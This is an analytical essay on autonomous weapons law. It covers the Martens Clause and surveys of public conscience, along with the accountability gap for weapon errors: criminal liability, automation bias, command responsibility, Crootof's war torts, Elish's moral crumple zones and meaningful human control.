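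The argument from humanity is that humane treatment requires compassion and judgement. A soldier who knows what pain is may hold fire when the law would allow a shot, but a machine lacks that reluctance. On this view, even an accurate machine would fail to respect human dignity, because it could not grasp the value of the life it was taking. If this argument is about the weapon itself, it also rules out mortar shells, which have no compassion either. It must therefore depend on whether a compassionate person made the decision, which returns to the dispute between Asaro and his critics over how specific that decision must be.

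Human Rights Watch relies on polls, experts and governments as evidence of public conscience. It puts more weight on experts than on polls because experts have thought about the subject for longer. It lists open letters from Nobel peace laureates, religious leaders and more than 3,500 scientists. The letters show that opposition was broad and serious, but not what share of experts agreed, because none of them was meant to count the people who would refuse to sign.

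The evidence from governments is stronger, but Human Rights Watch overstates it. In 2018, 26 states supported a ban, and nearly every state that spoke at the CCW's April meeting wanted to keep human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch treats a requirement of human control as equivalent to a ban on weapons without it. That is logically correct, but states such as the United States still opposed a ban. States could agree on the words "human control" because nobody had settled what the words required.

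The report's best precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which the CCW's members adopted in 1995, before any army regularly used them. Red Cross lawyers had urged governments to consider the Martens criteria, and campaigners showed photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The European Parliament then condemned deliberate blinding in the words of the clause. Humanity and conscience helped create a new law, much as Asaro's title suggests. Prohibiting the lasers still required a treaty, however, and states found that treaty easier to accept than one that would extend to missile defence.

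### Asking the public

Jason Millar and AJung Moon's April 2016 We Robot paper was about engaging the public on autonomous weapons. The University of Miami's *2016 We Robot* (2016) lists Millar at the University of Ottawa's law faculty and Moon, an engineer, at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne. Engaging the public involves more than polling it, because participants can hear arguments and change their minds. Asaro, the discussant, had taken a similar view of conscience in his chapter.

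Moon was a founder of Open Roboethics, which had published an international survey on the same subject five months earlier. More than 1,000 people from 54 countries answered, and 56 per cent opposed both developing and using the weapons. The most common reason, which 34 per cent of all respondents gave, was that "humans should always be the one to make life/death decisions". Fewer mentioned unreliable machines, the spread of the weapons or the lack of anyone to hold accountable.

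The respondents were volunteers, who probably care more about killer robots than the general public does. The sample also averages about twenty people per country, too few to support conclusions about any one country. The survey is more useful as a record of people's reasons than as an estimate of how many people hold them.

| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans, weighted to match the population | 55% opposed |
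| Open Roboethics, 2015 | More than 1,000 volunteers from 54 countries | 56% opposed |
| Horowitz, 2016 | Americans, not a representative sample | 48% opposed before hearing any context |
| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | 56% opposed |
| Belgian poll, 2018 | About 1,000 Belgians | 60% wanted Belgium to support a ban |
| Ipsos, 2018 | Adults in 26 countries | 61% opposed |

The political scientist Charli Carpenter ran the 2013 survey to test whether the public was as hostile to the weapons as Human Rights Watch claimed. Campaigners often quote a higher figure from it, 68 per cent, which leaves out everyone who was unsure. They also cite the 73 per cent of active-duty military personnel who were opposed. But a representative sample of 1,000 American adults would include only about six such people, so this figure means very little unless the pollsters sought out more. Carpenter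 acknowledged on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that the survey covered only Americans, whereas the diplomats who wrote of public conscience probably had the whole world in mind.

Crootof objected to the wording of Carpenter's survey. It described weapons that choose targets and fire "without a human in the loop", which respondents might have taken to mean weapons under no restraint. Nobody knew how many would have opposed a weapon that could fire by itself, but only within limits set beforehand.

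### Horowitz's experiment

Opponents of a ban also argue more generally that public opinion is too fickle and divided to stand in for the public conscience, according to Good Authority, a political science site. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested this in 2016. He asked some people roughly Carpenter's question. Others first read either that the weapons would protect American troops or that they would work better than the alternatives, and these people were more willing to support the weapons. Horowitz concluded that it was "too early" to argue that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the Martens Clause.

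Carpenter replied in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She pointed out that Horowitz had tried only contexts that favoured the weapons and had not asked anyone to imagine a robot that malfunctioned or killed civilians, although people in her own survey had raised exactly those fears. She also argued that he had measured when people set their conscience aside, rather than the conscience itself. When her own respondents explained their answers in their own words, opponents tended to give moral reasons, while most supporters wanted to protect their own side's forces and few mentioned sparing civilians.

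Horowitz answered in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that if a favourable description raises support, opinion is still malleable. He added that people should be careful about what they claim the public thinks.

Carpenter is right that the experiment was one-sided, so it cannot show where opinion would settle after a fair debate. Her distinction between moral and pragmatic reasons is less convincing. A mother who wants a robot to go into a building instead of her son has a moral reason, even if a researcher classifies it as military advantage. Horowitz infers too much from people changing their answers. Most people think killing is wrong but make an exception for self-defence, which doesn't mean they have no conscience about killing.

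### What the percentages can establish

The Ipsos polls are the largest and cover the most countries. The share of respondents opposed rose from 56 per cent in 2017 to 61 per cent in 2018, but the set of countries changed, so this may not be a real shift in opinion. A further Ipsos poll, published in early 2021, again found about three in five opposed, across 28 countries. Opinion varied widely between countries. In 2017, opposition was highest in Russia, at 69 per cent, while 60 per cent of Indians were in favour.

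If the Martens Clause is only a reminder about customary law, public opinion has no legal weight. Custom depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires, and a government may ignore its citizens. Russia's government did so in November 2026, when it helped to block binding rules. Votes in the UN General Assembly are better evidence of what governments think, though a state that votes for a new treaty may be conceding that the law does not yet forbid the weapons.

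Surveys are most useful if the Martens Clause is an aid to interpretation, provided they ask for reasons. Suppose a lawyer is unsure whether proportionality requires a human judgement about each attack. Opposition to autonomous weapons helps answer that question if it rests on the belief that only people should decide to kill, but not if it rests on the machines being unreliable, because a reliable machine would remove that objection. About a third of the Open Roboethics volunteers gave the first reason. A similar result from representative samples in many countries would carry some weight, though a court would still have to find an ambiguity in the rule first.

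If the clause is a source of law in its own right, surveys would have to settle legal questions that they cannot settle. Nobody has said what percentage of respondents establishes a dictate of public conscience, or whether opinion in India can offset opinion in Russia. A weapon could also become lawful because a survey question mentioned the troops. Horowitz modelled his work on an experiment by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino about a strike on a laboratory in Syria. A reader commenting on Carpenter's post quoted its finding that 52 per cent of the Americans questioned were willing to approve a nuclear strike that was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Anyone who treats a majority in a poll as the public conscience has to explain why that majority does not count.

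## Accident cases and liability law: who answers for the harm?

Even a reliable autonomous weapon will occasionally kill the wrong people. Suppose one mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in 1 of 200 engagements, and a commander authorises 40 engagements along a supply road. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.995^40). Suppose that in one of these engagements the weapon destroys a van with a family inside, although nobody meant to harm them and everyone followed the procedures.

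Lawyers call it the accountability gap when an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm and a court could not fairly hold anyone responsible under existing law. Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for the people involved in using such weapons. It considers this a serious loss because punishment deters others and shows victims that somebody has answered for what happened.

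### Who could be guilty of a crime?

In a 2012 paper, Oren Gross asked who could be criminally responsible when a robot does something that would be an international crime. For the van, the candidates include the commander, the soldier who launched the weapon, the programmers and the manufacturer. In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof considers the same people and sets aside some easy cases. A programmer who designs the weapon to attack civilians is a war criminal, and so is a commander who recklessly uses a weapon in a city when it cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. In her "hard case", as with the van, nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

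War crimes generally require intent or recklessness. The Red Cross's commentary on the 1977 protocol describes a reckless person as someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter and normally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". Ordinary negligence is not enough under either standard.

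The commander's guilt therefore depends on what he knew. If he never saw the test results, he was at most negligent. If he saw them and calculated the risk, he accepted an 18 per cent chance of error, which is far from knowing that the error would occur. Every officer who calls in artillery also accepts the possibility of error, so a court would have to ask whether the risk was reasonable. Suppose soldiers on the same road would have misidentified 1 vehicle in 100. Their chance of at least one error in 40 engagements would have been 33 per cent, so the commander chose the safer option.

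An army that authorises 1,000 such engagements should expect to destroy about five civilian vehicles, and the chance that it destroys none is under 1 per cent. The general who approves the programme can therefore be almost certain that it will destroy at least one, even though each commander considers this unlikely in any single engagement. Even so, the law does not treat a general who knows that some bombs will miss as someone who intends to attack civilians.

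Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes the difficulty as the difference between causation and attribution. The commander's order helped cause the deaths, but a prosecutor must still prove intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is hardest when the machine behaved unpredictably.

### Automation bias and the guilty mind

In a 2019 paper, Marta Bo asked how working with these weapons changes what soldiers and commanders know. Her abstract, published by We Robot, describes people who cannot assess the risk because the weapon is too complex, people who trust its output too much, and people who trust it so little that they ignore relevant information. Undue trust in a machine's output, called automation bias, matters legally because someone who never noticed a risk did not knowingly accept it.

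The example shows how such trust can develop. A commander who authorises 40 engagements has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no error at all. After a few such missions he has good reason to trust the weapon, and when it labels the van a military truck, he may not consider that it could be wrong. In that case he has been careless but not reckless, so a weapon's good record makes it harder to convict anyone when it makes one of its rare mistakes.

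In March 2003 a US Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew had little time to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

Distrusting the system can have the opposite legal effect. If the screen shows a warning that a vehicle may be civilian and the commander attacks anyway, a prosecutor has evidence that he knew of the risk. His criminal liability may therefore depend partly on what the designers chose to display.

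### Soldiers also go unpunished

Human soldiers often escape punishment for honest mistakes too. In August 2021, US forces in Kabul followed a Toyota for about eight hours, decided that it was carrying a bomb and destroyed it in a drone strike, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. People made every decision, yet the Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody. If the law allows such mistakes by people to go unpunished, it is unclear why a machine's mistake should require a culprit.

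Bo's answer has to be inferred from a more general argument about how the threat of punishment affects conduct before an attack. Bo and Woodcock (2019) write that criminal responsibility deters violations and raises the standard of precautions, and that armies may obey the law less if nobody can be held responsible. On this view, the law can acquit a careful soldier as long as careless ones still risk punishment. Punishment can't deter a machine, so the threat has to reach the people who decide to use it. If they can always plead that the weapon surprised them, they have less reason to check it.

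This is a good reason to keep commanders subject to criminal law, and it supports clear rules about what they must check beforehand. It does not show that a careful commander should go to prison over the van. Bo and Woodcock complained that the CCW's expert group had hardly discussed criminal responsibility.

### Why command responsibility does not fit

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be liable for crimes that subordinates commit if he had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Tribunals often apply a standard close to gross negligence, so the doctrine seems to offer a way to hold a commander liable even if he meant no harm.

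Crootof argues that command responsibility fails at each step when applied to autonomous weapons. The doctrine requires an underlying crime, and a weapon without intentions cannot commit one. It also requires effective control, which includes the power to punish, but nobody can punish a machine, and the machine may act too fast for anyone to stop it. Finally, a commander has "reason to know" only after receiving alarming information. The possibility that the weapon might err is not enough, because by that standard every commander would always be on notice about human soldiers too.

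The position changes after the first van, however. If every weapon of that model runs the same software, an error by one is a warning about all of them. A commander who hears of the error and authorises another 40 engagements without asking what went wrong may be directly guilty of recklessness.

Some lawyers would rewrite command responsibility so that negligent use of an autonomous weapon is a crime. Crootof replies that fatal accidents are so common in war that "every commander would be a war criminal". This is overstated, since she acknowledges that US military law already punishes culpably negligent killing and that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes. A court could limit the offence to gross failures, such as using a weapon that nobody had tested. Her stronger objection is moral. She argues that it would be unjust to brand someone a war criminal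 for something a machine did that the person could not have predicted.

One problem with command responsibility is that it treats the weapon as a soldier. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, argues that the choice of comparison determines the legal answer in advance. If the machine is compared to a weapon, it is lawful as long as someone can use it lawfully. If it is compared to a combatant, it must be able to tell civilians from soldiers by itself, which she thought no machine could then do. The weapon comparison understates the machine's independence, while the combatant comparison overstates it.

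Crootof also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers and military animals, which act unpredictably and cannot be guilty of war crimes. Neither comparison helps, because the law bans child soldiers to protect the children, and there is almost no law on military animals. She concludes that states need some new law, and admits that she switched between the weapon and soldier comparisons in her earlier work.

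### War torts: making the state pay

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. In 2016 Crootof proposed the "war tort", a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a state owes reparation, whether or not any individual committed a crime. She illustrates the difference between a crime and a war tort with Henry Wirz, a Confederate officer tried for the deaths of Union prisoners in his camp. If he enjoyed killing them, he deserved punishment, but if he did his best with the food and space he had, the Confederacy should have paid and nobody should have called him a criminal.

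Much of the law Crootof needs already exists. States are responsible for violations by their armed forces and must make full reparation. She would attribute whatever an autonomous weapon does to the state that deploys it. Reparation can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation, or giving "satisfaction", such as an apology or an admission of the breach. The state cannot bring back the family in the van, so it would owe their relatives money and probably an acknowledgement.

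She would also make the state strictly liable, so it would pay no matter how careful it had been. Under a negligence rule, the relatives would have to prove that a programmer, tester or officer was careless, and none of them may have been. Strict liability also makes a state consider how often it uses the weapon, since even careful use will cause accidents. The state could reduce what it owes only by proving that the victims had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

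The 2016 proposal has a weakness, because strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness but not a violation. If the attack on the van was a reasonable mistake, the state can argue that it broke no rule. Crootof's second article with the main title *War Torts* (2022) addresses this problem, noting that under present law nobody is liable for harm that is lawful but unintended. Crootof's later *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI* calls for a mechanism to compensate "all harmed civilians". This would serve the van's relatives better, but it would make the weapon's autonomy irrelevant, since the family in Kabul would have the same claim.

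### Can anyone make a state pay, and is paying enough?

States have seldom agreed to let anyone enforce such claims. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved consent. In 2016 only 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted its jurisdiction in general, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. Crootof therefore suggests a special tribunal with independent representatives who could sue for the victims. A single country could also open its own courts to such claims, though she expects this would cause diplomatic trouble.

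She thinks states might agree because a terrible accident would otherwise lead to demands for criminal trials. But she reports that states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, and few have entered into force. Even a judgment may achieve little. She opens the article with the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. The European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible in July 2025, and Russia dismissed the ruling.

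"An Internet of Torts", which Crootof brought to We Robot in 2018, is about civilian devices that a company can still control after selling them. If the company remotely disables a car because the owner has missed a payment, someone may be hurt, yet contract terms and narrow readings of tort law tend to protect the company. Crootof wants the law to hold such companies liable more often. As with war torts, she would make the organisation that controls the risk pay for the harm. An injured car owner can at least go to court, but Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that "you don't really have liability in war."

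Even if states did pay, they might just be buying their way out of blame. Crootof quotes the legal scholar John Coffee: "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". In the example, a state that pays $1 million for each vehicle its weapon destroys by mistake would expect to pay $5,000 per engagement, while a single Hellfire missile costs more than $100,000. Compensation on that scale would help the relatives but would hardly discourage a rich state from using the weapon.

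Crootof replies that war torts would exist alongside war crimes, so a reckless commander could still go to prison while his government paid. She also thinks states resist moral blame more than they resist paying. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The United States soon offered compensation and in 1996 agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault. Crootof infers that states would accept responsibility more easily for a wrong that carried no criminal guilt. That is possible, but the case also shows that a powerful state can already pay without accepting responsibility, and a new legal category would give it no obvious reason to stop doing so.

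### Elish's accidents

While Crootof looked for someone whom the law could fairly hold responsible, Madeleine Elish studied whom people actually blame. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame and so protects the machine's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops the idea from two well-known accidents and then applies it to self-driving cars.

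At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and drained the water from around the core. Someone had also left valves closed after a test two days earlier, which cut off the backup supply, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level around the core, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

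Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission criticised the management and the control room, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she argues that the headlines left out the people who had designed the control room, saved money on valve tests and kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe.

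Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and one of the pilots had pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. Pilots can normally recover from such a stall by lowering the nose. But the stall alarm stopped when the readings went outside the range it accepted and sounded again whenever the pilot began to lower the nose, which discouraged the crew from correcting their fatal error. Crootof, who had been Elish's discussant, cites Elish's draft on the crash in *War Torts*.

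Elish's article opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It was written before it was clear whether the safety driver would face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This fits the pattern Elish describes, in which an operator absorbs blame that belongs to others. But investigators also found that the driver had been watching her phone, so she may have deserved some of the blame.

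Elish chose these cases because they illustrate the concept, so they cannot show how often it happens. None of them involves a weapon, although We Robot's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* describes a 2016 draft that also covered automated warfare. Flight 655 is a useful test of the concept. Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter, but the Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked properly and that the crew, under stress, had reported a climbing aircraft as descending. Blame moved from the machine to its operators, as Elish would predict, but the Navy did not publicly punish any of them.

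That outcome and the one in Kabul suggest that the idea applies only partly to weapons. A power company or a car maker can gain from letting an employee take the blame. An army also needs its soldiers to trust it, and it faces less pressure to punish anyone when the victims are foreign civilians.

### Human control as a remedy

If nobody can fairly answer for what a weapon does alone, one remedy is to keep a person in control. Roff and Moyes, in a briefing paper for the CCW's 2016 talks, start from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Their other basic premise, according to the military command paper *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), is that merely pressing a button when a computer signals to do so does not count as control, a view Asaro shares.

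*On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships* (McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, 2019) is an early version of the paper that Asaro discussed at We Robot in 2020. In it, McCoy and colleagues weigh the benefits of meaningful human control against its drawbacks. People cope better than machines with unusual cases, catch some of the machine's errors and can take moral responsibility. But they are slower and sometimes more biased, they may struggle when a machine suddenly hands control to them, and they lose skills they rarely use. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on the setting.

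If an operator must approve each of the 40 engagements and catches half of the weapon's errors, the chance of destroying at least one civilian vehicle falls from 18 to about 10 per cent. When an error does get through, an identifiable person has approved it, but Crootof points out that this does not close the accountability gap. A well-trained operator with good information and a well-tested weapon may still approve a mistake without intent or recklessness, so an investigator would know who was in control but would have no crime to charge. The operator could easily become Elish's moral crumple zone.

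Whether approval amounts to control depends on how much time and information the operator has. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article in a technology and society magazine, objects that the phrase could cover someone who merely releases a weapon from 4,000 miles away. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns of "moral outsourcing", in which people under stress leave ethical and legal responsibility to an AI system because it seems objective. Elish describes the reverse, but both can happen in the same case if the operator relies on the machine before the attack and the institution blames the operator afterwards.

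An inquiry into the van would probably do the same. It would name the operator who approved the attack or, if there was no operator, the commander who authorised the 40 engagements. To look further, the investigators would need to know who had seen the 1-in-200 figure, whether the tests had covered roads like this one and what the screen showed. Those questions lead to the designers. Crootof does not think the law should punish designers for such choices, but while working at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, she argued that they should feel morally accountable for them. She cites a DARPA urban reconnaissance project in which an ethics group asked for an interface that was easier to understand and less likely to bias its user. The engineers accepted the changes as simply good engineering.
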